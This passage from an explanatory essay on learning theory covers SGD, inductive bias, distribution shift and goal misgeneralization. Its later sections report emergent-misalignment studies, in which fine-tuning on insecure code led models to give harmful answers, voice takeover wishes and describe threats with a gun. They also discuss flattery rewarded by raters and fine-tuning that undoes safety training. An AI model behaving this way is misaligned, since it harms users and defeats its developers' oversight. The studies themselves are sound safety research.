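The weight that fits both examples is 2. The empirical risk over the two examples fell from 10 at the start to 6.4 after one step and about 0.26 after two. At w = 0 the derivative is −4 on the first example and −16 on the second. Their average, −10, is the derivative of the empirical risk, consistent with the claim about averages.

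Too large a step can overshoot the best weight. With a step size of 0.3 instead of 0.1 at the second step, the weight would have jumped from 0.4 to 4.24, further from 2 than before. A very small step size would avoid this but make training slow. If the second example were (2, 6), no single weight would fit both examples, and SGD with a constant step size would keep moving the weight back and forth as it switched between them. For this reason, developers often reduce the step size as training goes on.

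### Why a poor optimizer can be the best learner

SGD is slow at finding an exact minimum. Bottou and Bousquet (2008), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, explain why it may nevertheless produce the best model. They use the standard decomposition mentioned earlier, which can be written as a formula. Let f* be the best conceivable function, f_H the best model in the hypothesis class, f_n the model with the lowest empirical risk, and f the model that the search actually returns. Then

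R_P(f) − R_P(f*) = [R_P(f_H) − R_P(f*)] + [R_P(f_n) − R_P(f_H)] + [R_P(f) − R_P(f_n)]

The bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. (The estimation error is the difference between the risks of two models, unlike the estimation gap of the earlier sections, which is the difference between one model's risk and its empirical risk.) More examples lower the estimation error but take time to process. Stopping the search early saves time but increases the optimization error.

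How precisely developers should minimize the empirical risk depends on whether they run out of examples or computing time first. If examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, they may as well minimize it very precisely. Bottou and Bousquet call this *small-scale* learning. In *large-scale* learning, computing time runs out before the examples do, so finding a more exact minimum leaves less time for new examples.

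The table compares four methods. Ordinary gradient descent uses all n examples at every step, and SGD uses one. Each also has a second-order version, which corrects the step for the curvature of the loss. Here d is the number of parameters, κ measures how much the curvature of the loss varies between directions, and ν depends on the noise in the gradients. The exponent α lies between 1/2 and 1 and is higher when the estimation error falls faster with more data. The entries leave out constant factors.

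| Method | Work per step | Steps until the empirical risk is within ρ of its minimum | Time until the excess risk is within about ε of its floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nd | κ log(1/ρ) | d²κ ε^(−1/α) log²(1/ε) |
| Second-order gradient descent | d² + nd | log log(1/ρ) | d² ε^(−1/α) log(1/ε) log log(1/ε) |
| SGD | d | νκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ε |
| Second-order SGD | d² | ν/ρ | d²ν/ε |

SGD is a poor optimizer. Reducing ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about twice as many steps with gradient descent, but 100 times as many with SGD. SGD does better in the last column of the table. If α is 1/2, reducing ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as long with SGD, but more than 100 times as long with gradient descent.

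SGD suits this problem because the empirical risk is only an estimate. If a finite sample leaves the risk uncertain by 0.01, there's little point in bringing the empirical risk within 0.0001 of its minimum. Gradient descent is efficient at reaching that precision, but it has to go through the whole dataset at each step. SGD reaches a rough answer with little computation and spends the remaining time on fresh examples. SGD's row in the table doesn't depend on n, the number of training examples, so with a large enough dataset SGD can reach a given accuracy on the whole training set without having visited every example.

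Second-order SGD needs fewer steps, but the computation per step grows with the square of the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, each step takes 10^18 operations, compared with 10^9 for plain SGD.

Bottou and Bousquet derived the table for models that are linear in their parameters, with convex losses, and compared upper bounds on the errors as the problem grows. Their results do not automatically apply to neural networks. But the basic trade-off does not seem to depend on convexity, and language model pretraining, where computing time is very expensive, looks like their large-scale case.

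### Searching for programs directly

SGD does worst where a short, exact rule explains the data but an almost correct version of the rule is no better than guessing. The standard example is *parity*. Each input is a string of 100 bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in ten hidden positions is odd or even. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten positions. Statistically, this is an easy problem, because each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits is less than one in 60,000.

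Gradient methods struggle here because a wrong set of positions agrees with the true label on exactly half of all inputs, even if nine of its ten positions are right. The loss therefore gives almost no sign of progress until the whole set is correct. Singhal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified form of SGD that updates one parameter at a time on fresh examples. To reliably reduce the error to 25%, it needs at least on the order of √N / 2^b examples, where N is the number of possible sets and b is the number of bits to which the computer rounds each derivative. Here N is about 17 trillion, so √N is about four million, but at 16 bits the bound drops to about 60 examples. The theorem is therefore not very informative for a problem of this size, and their experiments are more convincing.

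They compared SGD with a method they called LLM-ERM in 2025 and have since renamed LLM-PV, for "propose and verify". They give a language model 100 labelled examples, and it writes up to five candidate Python programs. A computer runs the candidates on 100 other examples, discards those that fail to run, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. They don't feed the results on the second set back to the language model. The method still selects by average loss, but it doesn't use SGD, and the language model's guesses replace exhaustive enumeration. If a fraction p of those guesses are good, the method needs roughly 1/p of them to find a good one, however many programs exist.

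With GPT-5-Thinking as the proposer and access to tools for running code, LLM-PV scored 100% on ten of thirteen tasks with inputs of length 100, including the ten-position parity, palindromes and recognizing prime numbers. Networks with one to two billion parameters, trained by SGD on the same 200 examples, scored between 50% and 52% on the parity. More data did not help, as a network with 75 million parameters trained on 100,000 examples labelled all of them correctly but scored 50.7% on new ones. SGD lowered the empirical risk in this case, but it found a model that memorized the examples, although another model with the same empirical risk would have labelled the new ones correctly too.

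The comparison is weaker evidence against SGD than it looks, because GPT-5-Thinking was itself trained by gradient methods on an enormous amount of text, much of which presumably discusses parity and primes, while the small networks saw only the examples. Tools also made a large difference, since the same model scored 50.4% on the parity task without them. A program can find the hidden positions with ordinary algebra by treating each example as an equation in which it matters only whether numbers are odd or even, and the model may have done this. LLM-PV did no better than chance on a task based on the cryptographic function SHA-256. A short correct program exists for that task too, but the examples contain no hint of it.

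LLM-PV performed about as well as standard methods on five ordinary datasets, such as one for predicting people's income. Singhal and colleagues do not propose it as a general replacement for deep learning, and they expect the share of good proposals to fall as the required programs get longer or less familiar. No one knows a short program for recognizing cows in photographs, and a language model is unlikely to guess one within five attempts.

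A loss can also guide a search through programs, as long as partial success lowers it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a search that builds programs in layers, using the loss to choose the parts, and compares it with random choices from the same permitted parts. Of the programs from the guided search, 45% had an accuracy above 70%, compared with 2% of the random ones. So whether a half-right answer scores better than a wrong one seems to matter more than whether the search runs over programs or parameters. Photographs and ordinary text apparently offer plenty of this partial credit, since a detector that has learned only to notice horns already does better than guessing.

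### Cost and track record

According to LIMSWiki, if the steps shrink at a suitable rate and some mild conditions hold, SGD converges to the global minimum of a convex function, but otherwise generally only to a local minimum, a point where the function is lower than at nearby points. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, so only the weaker guarantee applies.

Developers rarely use plain stochastic gradient descent. The idea goes back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951, and researchers have since added many refinements. *Momentum* carries over part of the previous step, which reduces oscillation. Adam, published in 2014, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter, based on how large its recent gradients have been. The original proof that Adam converges was incomplete, and later work showed that it does not converge on some convex problems. Adam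 and its variants still became the dominant methods because they worked well in practice. Muon, a more recent method that adjusts whole matrices of parameters at once, first attracted attention in contests to train a small language model as fast as possible.

The field has generally chosen its methods by how well they work, and Cotra's case for gradient descent on neural networks is also empirical. At large scale, this approach has been the most powerful and cost-effective one for many tasks, including vision, language, games and protein folding, often where other techniques had done poorly. It also requires little of the data or the loss, and developers don't need to know in advance what a solution looks like. A Bayesian would average the predictions of many models instead of searching for one, but doing this exactly is infeasible for large networks.

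This track record is good evidence that SGD will do well on similar tasks, but not that it finds the best model in the class. Sometimes we can tell that it has reached the minimum, as when the network in the parity experiment fitted every training label. This does not conflict with the hardness results, which concern worst cases and much smaller classes. Even when SGD reaches the minimum, many other models reach it too, and SGD's bias toward some of them determines which one developers get. For a large language model, nobody knows the lowest loss that its parameters could achieve on the training text, so nobody can say how far above that minimum the training run stopped.

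## Which of the many low-loss models training returns

The *inductive bias* of a training method is whatever makes it return one model rather than another that fits the training data equally well. It matters for the intended objective because models with equal training loss can behave very differently on inputs the training data did not cover.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on ordinary data and then on a copy with random labels. One dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. With the same training settings, a network with about 1.6 million parameters learned to match every training label in both cases, and random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On new photographs,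 the network was right 85.75% of the time after training on true labels and 9.78% of the time after training on random ones, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

Any guarantee that depends only on the hypothesis class, the training method and the number of examples must hold for both the true and the random labels. The estimation gap was about 90 percentage points with random labels, so no such guarantee can give a smaller bound for the true labels, where the gap was about 14 points. The experiment also counts against the idea that SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the class, since the models it reaches evidently include some that memorize noise.

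Explicit penalties explain little of the difference. Removing weight decay and random cropping of the images lowered test accuracy on the true labels only from 89.05% to 85.75%. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters that can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) showed that networks trained on random labels still learn something about the images, because their parameters align with the main directions in which the images vary. Training on random labels first can therefore help a network learn real labels afterwards, though in some settings it hurts. Researchers also found that test error often follows a *double descent* as networks grow. It falls, rises until the network is just large enough to fit all the training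 data, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Testing a network on new photographs easily reveals whether it has memorized random labels. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied models that score about the same on such a test. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if the procedure could return many models with about the same risk on the training distribution P.

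The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from the same pretrained model. They tested the copies on the ordinary ImageNet test photographs, damaged versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

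| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's ordinary test score was also a poor guide to its score on damaged photographs, so picking the copy with the best test score would not reliably produce a robust model. The larger model was more accurate everywhere, but its copies still differed. On ObjectNet, the copies had similar average scores, but two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about half of the pictures, compared with about a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

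D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Their evidence is weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied between copies within several skin types, but the variation looked larger than sampling noise would produce for only one type.

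The copies failed in different ways under changed conditions, which suggests that which features each copy relied on depended on the random seed and was not determined by the training data. If they had failed because the training data rewarded the wrong feature, they should all have failed in much the same way.

### Small norms and large margins

The tie-break is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and the answer 5. The weights (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly. For a new input (1, 0), they predict 5, 0 and 1 respectively.

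With squared error, every SGD step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. A search that starts at (0, 0) can therefore only reach multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2) itself. This is also the solution with the smallest *norm*, the length of an arrow drawn from (0, 0) to the weights. Its norm is about 2.2, compared with 2.5 and 5 for the others. Researchers call this tendency an *implicit bias* because the loss contains no term for the norm. The result also depends on the starting point, so the same search from (2, −1) would end at (3, 1), and the model would predict 3.

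Classifiers that use the logistic loss have a related bias. Once a linear classifier gets every example right, larger weights lower the loss further, so the weights keep growing. An example with a large margin m contributes a loss of about exp(−m), so as the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins make up most of the total loss and have the most influence on gradient descent's updates. In the limit, gradient descent finds the dividing line with the widest possible gap between the two classes. This seems sensible, since small changes to an input are then less likely to change its predicted label.

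It is less clear how much of this carries over to deep networks. Some very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, but others do not. The bias towards small norms was also present when networks fitted random labels, so it alone cannot guarantee good predictions. Zhang and colleagues conceded that this bias does not explain why some network designs generalize better than others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) adds that bounds based on norms and margins are typically vacuous for networks that fit all their training data.

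Linear models show how a perfect fit to noisy data can be harmless. In an analysis that Sterkenburg and colleagues review, the learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which predicts well, and a spiky part, which fits the noise. The spikes are so narrow that new inputs rarely fall on them.

### How much of parameter space a solution fills

Another account begins with the fact that many parameter settings can compute the same function. If training picked at random among the low-loss settings, it would usually return a function that a large share of them compute. Counting possible solutions, as some arguments about scheming AI do, can therefore mislead unless each solution is weighted by the share of these settings that compute it.

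These shares can differ enormously. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², both have to be close to zero, and only about 0.008% of settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss is (ab)², only one has to be close to zero, and about 5.6% of settings qualify. Networks resemble the second case more, because each layer multiplies what the previous layer produced.

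Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* makes this precise. As ε approaches 0, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that λ is d/2 if the data determine all d parameters, and that each direction the data leave free lowers it. In the example, λ is 1 for the first loss and 1/2 for the second.

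The main results concern a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the formula for the weight Z that this learner assigns to a region around a solution with average loss ℓ:

−ln Z ≈ nℓ + λ ln n

If two solutions have the same loss, the learner favors the one with the lower λ. With a million examples and a difference of 1 in λ, the odds in its favor are about a million to one. With few enough examples, the learner can also favor a simpler solution over a more accurate one. If the simpler solution's loss is higher by 0.001 but its λ is lower by 100, the learner favors it until n/ln n reaches 100,000, at about 1.4 million examples.

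SGD is not a Bayesian learner, though, and may not find the settings to which such a learner would assign the highest probability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this but cite an experiment in which SGD behaved similarly. Small networks built like language models learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, they first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that memorized the training problems. More training steps thus had the effect that the formula predicts for more training examples.

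In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training data and only much later switches to a general rule. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the learning coefficient to this switch. The coefficient can explain why the network ends up with the general rule, but the long delay seems to depend on how SGD moves through parameter space. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

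Researchers can now estimate learning coefficients for the parts of billion-parameter models. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, these estimates alone cannot identify the computation behind a change. A low learning coefficient is therefore no evidence that a model computes what its developers wanted.

### Simplicity

*Patterning* (2026) treats λ as a measure of a solution's complexity, so volume and simplicity here favour the same models. Other researchers measure simplicity by how smooth a function is, or by the length of the shortest program that computes it. The common claim is that networks generalize because training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data. This would also explain the second fall in double descent, since a larger class may contain simpler functions that fit the data.

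The random-label experiment is consistent with this. Nearly every random assignment of ten labels to 50,000 photographs takes about 166,000 bits to describe, and a model that reproduces the labels needs about as many. For a model that long, the earlier bound based on description length allows a gap of more than 100%, so it rules nothing out. True labels follow patterns, so a model that fits them can have a much shorter description.

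Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems give better guarantees for small classes of models, regardless of what the individual models are like. The simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, and a description that is short in one code can be long in another. The number of parameters is not a reliable measure either, since the curves y = sin(αx) have only one parameter but form a class with infinite VC dimension. In their view, people appeal to simplicity where they lack a theorem.

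Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the bounds based on description length, which may look like that theorem, are tight only under an assumption about the problem, namely that the models that fit the data happen to be short in a code chosen beforehand. This seems right, because the bound holds for every code, including one that gives its shortest descriptions to absurd functions. We can use the bound to certify that a particular network generalizes, but not to explain why the code suits photographs and text. The code may suit them because the world is simple in the relevant way, or because people collect and organize data in ways that make simple patterns available.

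Training does not always return the shortest program that fits the examples. The parity rule takes one line of code, but the network in the previous section memorized its examples instead of learning the rule.

### Is risk the wrong thing to study?

Some supporters of singular learning theory conclude that ERM is a poor foundation for a theory of learning. Like Minka, they object that it starts from the loss function and neglects how the data arise. ERM also compares models only by their risk, which leaves out most of what the models do. For example, two classifiers that are each right half the time have the same risk even if they give opposite answers to every question. The theory of ERM usually aims for a worst-case bound, which is too loose to explain much about neural networks.

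As with Minka's objection, the standard reply is that ERM is a way to come close to the best model in a given class. Someone who only wants good predictions doesn't need to model the whole distribution first, and Vapnik advised against solving a more general problem on the way to a specific one. Learning theorists admit that insisting on the worst possible distribution is a weakness.

Low risk also limits how often two classifiers like those in the example can disagree. If two models each mislabel 3% of photographs from P, they can disagree on at most 6% of them, because whenever they disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them is wrong. But this limit applies only to photographs from P. On other photographs, they may disagree as often as the copies of ResNet-50 did on ObjectNet. Risk is therefore an adequate summary of a model only for someone who will use it under the training conditions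 and cares about the chosen loss.

### Do skills generalize better than values?

If training does favour simple solutions, that may do more to help a model's skills generalize than to help the values its developers intended. One reason is that general skills lower almost any loss, while the intended values lower it only where the feedback reflects them accurately. Knowledge and planning help a model even when some labels are wrong or the training environment has a bug. But if raters sometimes prefer flattery to honesty, a model that flatters them will have a lower loss than an honest one.

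Mistakes in skills also tend to get corrected later. A model that has picked up a false rule about logarithms will get wrong answers, and may notice the mistake when its code fails. A learned tendency to make users dependent on the model has no comparable check, because the model judges its conduct by the values it already has.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the problem could arise even with perfect feedback. They suppose that the intended behaviour has the lowest loss but is complex, with many rules and exceptions, while a shortcut is simpler and has only slightly higher loss. By the formula above, a Bayesian learner then puts more probability on the shortcut until it has seen enough data. They suggest that structures associated with alignment might also be more fragile than core capabilities when conditions change, and cite research in which a little fine-tuning undid safety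 training.

But the formula does not specify which solution is the simple one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the intended behaviour is the complex one, and they give reasons for this. If simplicity depends on the language of description, as Sterkenburg and colleagues argue, then which solution is simple depends largely on what a model has already learned. A model pretrained on human writing has presumably learned what honesty is, so becoming honest may require only a small change. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves call fine-tuning and human feedback "surprisingly effective" at turning text predictors into assistants.

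The claim about self-correction also needs qualification. A model's skills can be corrected against reality only where results come back, and a bad forecast about 2060 can't be checked against results yet. A model that aims to do what its developers meant could also treat their feedback as evidence and correct its values, although training would first have to give it that aim. The first reason, that flawed feedback harms values more than skills, seems stronger than the appeal to simplicity. It is mainly about misspecification, and would hold even if training had no bias towards simple solutions.

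### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes expressed a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It is a good test case because at least two solutions fit the new data. The model could write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or it could behave badly in general, and the loss on the code examples does not directly penalize either.

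Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier work that found training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. In their own experiments, lower training loss usually went with more misalignment. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with various step-size schedules, looking for a run that was better aligned at the same or lower loss. On their larger sets of questions, the largest such improvement in alignment was only about 2 to 5 points out of 100. This suggests that the general solution is hard to avoid by changing the schedule, though they tried this on only one model and one dataset.

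Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, are more optimistic. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. Because almost any fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training, they compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Given the words "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model continued "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

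Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others became misaligned with only one seed, so the seed can affect a model's behavior as well as its accuracy on blurred photographs. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, although a few very large models account for much of it.

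Misalignment appeared late in the seven runs that showed it. On average, the last checkpoint without a significant effect had already learned 93% of the task, though a small effect could have gone undetected. The figure was at least 90% in five of the runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. GPT-4o's developer does not give outsiders access to checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead used a much smaller step size for that model. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

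Early stopping worked much less well for reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, the correlation with size rose to 0.90, and no run could retain 90% of the task without misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that restricting a model's internal features during training also has limits, because misalignment came back when training continued for several passes over the data.

The difference between code and medical advice fits the findings of Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test question was from the average representation of the training questions. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 model-dataset combinations. Medical advice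 is closer than code to questions about harm and safety, so we would expect misalignment to appear sooner with medical advice. The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of single answers, because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from each network's best-performing layer.

They also argue against the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, distance predicted harmfulness poorly on average, though it still predicted harmfulness for one of the four models. They found no single internal direction of misalignment common to all datasets. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised the misalignment of a model trained on medical data from 4.5% to 15.3%. This is good evidence against a single mechanism, but personas might still contribute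 in some cases.

The studies disagree most clearly about model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code had no consistent effect on models below 200 billion parameters, while Li and colleagues found harmful answers in models with 27 to 32 billion. This may be partly because Schreiber and Goldstein use sentence completions and subtract the effect of training on secure code, while Li and colleagues directly score answers to chat questions. The findings on loss are easier to reconcile, because a model can nearly reach its best performance on a task before its loss stops falling. Stopping training early can therefore help even if misalignment tracks the loss.

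Two studies found that the phenomenon depends partly on the form of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed at first to cure misaligned models almost at once, but much of this effect came from the length of the responses in the training data. When the lengths were equalized, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. Li and colleagues found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

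Emergent misalignment therefore only partly supports the claim that skills generalize better than values. In its favor, training on a few thousand narrow examples can undo good conduct learned earlier. But the bad conduct did generalize, and it grew weaker in situations less like the training data, as one might expect of a skill. A direct test of the claim would measure how far a skill and a value spread from the same training data, and none of these studies did that.

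## When the situations of use differ from the training data

The copies of ResNet-50 in the previous section diverged on unusual photographs because the training data did not determine which features they should use. Sometimes the training data do determine which feature a model uses, but that feature fails later. The shift gap, R_Q(f) − R_P(f), can then be large even if ERM finds the model with the lowest risk on the training distribution P.

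### The cow detector with numbers

Suppose half of all photographs show a cow, and in 98% of the training photographs the background matches the label, meaning grass when there is a cow and sand when there isn't. The *grass rule* labels a photograph "cow" whenever it shows grass, so it is wrong on 2% of the training photographs. The *shape rule* labels a photograph "cow" whenever a cow's outline is visible, and it is wrong on 3% because some cows are half hidden. On the railway line where the company uses the detector, the background matches the label only half the time.

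| Rule | Error in training | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cow if there is grass | 2% | 50% |
| Cow if there is an outline | 3% | 3% |
| Cow if there is either | about 1% | about 26% |

With 100 training photographs, the grass rule would make about two mistakes and the second rule about three, so chance could easily make the second rule look better. With 10,000, they would make about 200 and 300, and ERM would almost certainly choose the grass rule. More data from the same farms therefore makes ERM more likely to choose the worse rule.

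The third row is for a network that can combine both features, assuming that cows are equally likely to be half hidden on either background. In training, about three quarters of the photographs with grass but no outline contain a hidden cow, so "cow" is the right guess, but only about 6% of such photographs contain one in use. The combined rule has the lowest risk of the three in training but still fails badly on the line.

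Whether ERM favors grass depends on how rare the exceptions are. If the background matched in only 94% of training photographs, the shape rule would have the lowest risk of the three, and ERM would choose it.

### Kinds of shift

The probability of an example with input x and label y is P(x) × P(y | x). In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. A new camera or a foggier season might cause this. In *posterior drift*, P(y | x) changes, as when two groups of readers disagree about whether the same sentence is offensive.

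*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) instead distinguishes *diversity shift*, where new inputs come from a region that training never covered, from *correlation shift*, where a coincidental association in the training data weakens or reverses. The cow detector faces correlation shift. Whether it also faces covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. A person can usually tell from the whole photograph whether it contains a cow, wherever the photograph comes from. But for a model that extracts only outline and background, the probability of a cow given grass and no outline falls from about 75% to 6%.

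Using the model can also cause a shift, as with the recommendation system mentioned earlier. Researchers call this *performative* shift. Suppose the detector triggers a horn, and cows learn to keep off the open track. Most of the remaining cows near the line might then stand among bushes, where the shape rule misses them. Maier and colleagues point out that the objective then changes as the parameters change. This can happen between rounds of training, or within a single run if the model keeps learning while people use it.

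### When reweighting the examples helps

If developers know how Q differs from P, they can sometimes correct for it by giving each training example z the weight w(z) = Q(z)/P(z). The weighted average loss then estimates the deployment risk, because

E_P[w(z) × ℓ(f, z)] = E_Q[ℓ(f, z)]

Photographs with mismatched backgrounds make up 2% of the training set and 50% of the photographs in use, so each mismatched training photograph gets a weight of 25, and each matched one gets about 0.51. The grass rule's weighted error is 0.02 × 25, or 50%, and the shape rule's is still 3%, so ERM on the weighted data picks the shape rule.

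The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few photographs. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 weighted photographs give about the same precision as 780 unweighted ones from the railway line. The developers also need to know the weights. Under pure covariate shift, the weights depend only on the inputs, so the developers can estimate them using unlabelled photographs from the line. Here the weights also depend on the labels, so someone must label some of the new photographs or make an assumption about them.

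Reweighting fails if Q includes situations that P excludes. If no training photograph shows a cow on sand, there is no such example to weight more heavily. Reweighting may also do little for a network that can fit every training example. When all the losses are zero, every weighted average of them is zero, so the weights don't change which models have the lowest empirical risk, though they may affect which of those models SGD finds.

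Posterior drift between groups is a further problem if the model has to serve all of them. Suppose 90% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size would call a certain sentence offensive. A model that doesn't know which group it is serving does best to answer "offensive", and will be wrong 45% of the time, compared with 15% if it knows the group. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves that ERM on pooled data is suboptimal in such cases, however much data there is, and that giving the model information about the group can close part of the gap to the optimum.

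### The pneumonia classifier

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a failure much like the cow detector's. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

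A neural network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The network could have achieved much of the first figure by telling the two hospital systems apart. Another network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of their images. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861, because more than 90% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. When the researchers tested the first network on each system separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

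Other differences between the hospitals might have explained this, so Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two systems and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the systems. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When the rate was 9% in one system and 1% in the other, it did better on new images from the training hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

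The Indiana figures are imprecise, since that dataset contained only 39 images with pneumonia, and networks trained on a single hospital system showed no significant drop there. Still, the controlled experiment is good evidence that the network learned a shortcut because the pooled data came from hospitals with different pneumonia rates. The shortcut reflected a real pattern in that data. An X-ray from Mount Sinai was much more likely to show pneumonia, and using that fact lowered the risk on P.

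### The agent that ignored the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent (a model that takes a series of actions) to play CoinRun. In this simple video game, a character starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

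The share of coins collected is a misleading measure here because a character that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In training, running right and seeking the coin always earned the same reward, so the data favoured neither, and the inductive bias determined which one the agent learned. In the cow detector, by contrast, the grass rule had a lower risk than the shape rule. The tie in reward suggests that a few exceptions could be enough to favour seeking the coin, and Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022),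 in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got a similar result with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each training level. After this training, their agent found coins anywhere.

It is hard to say exactly what the original agent had learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so different parts of the network had apparently learned different proxies for the coin. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The training reward had not distinguished between pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

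### What separates goal misgeneralization from ordinary error

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a model keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The CoinRun agent still played skillfully but went to the wrong place, whereas an agent that falls into the first pit in a new kind of level has only lost its skills.

Langosco and colleagues define this by two conditions. The agent earns little reward in the new environment, and the pursuit of some goal explains its actions better than a fixed set of reactions does. To test the second condition, they compare the probability of the observed path under a mixture of agents with different goals and under a mixture of "devices" that respond mechanically to whatever is in front of them. In a test on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid, paths that led efficiently to the goal's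 old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. Paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point had a probability of about 7%.

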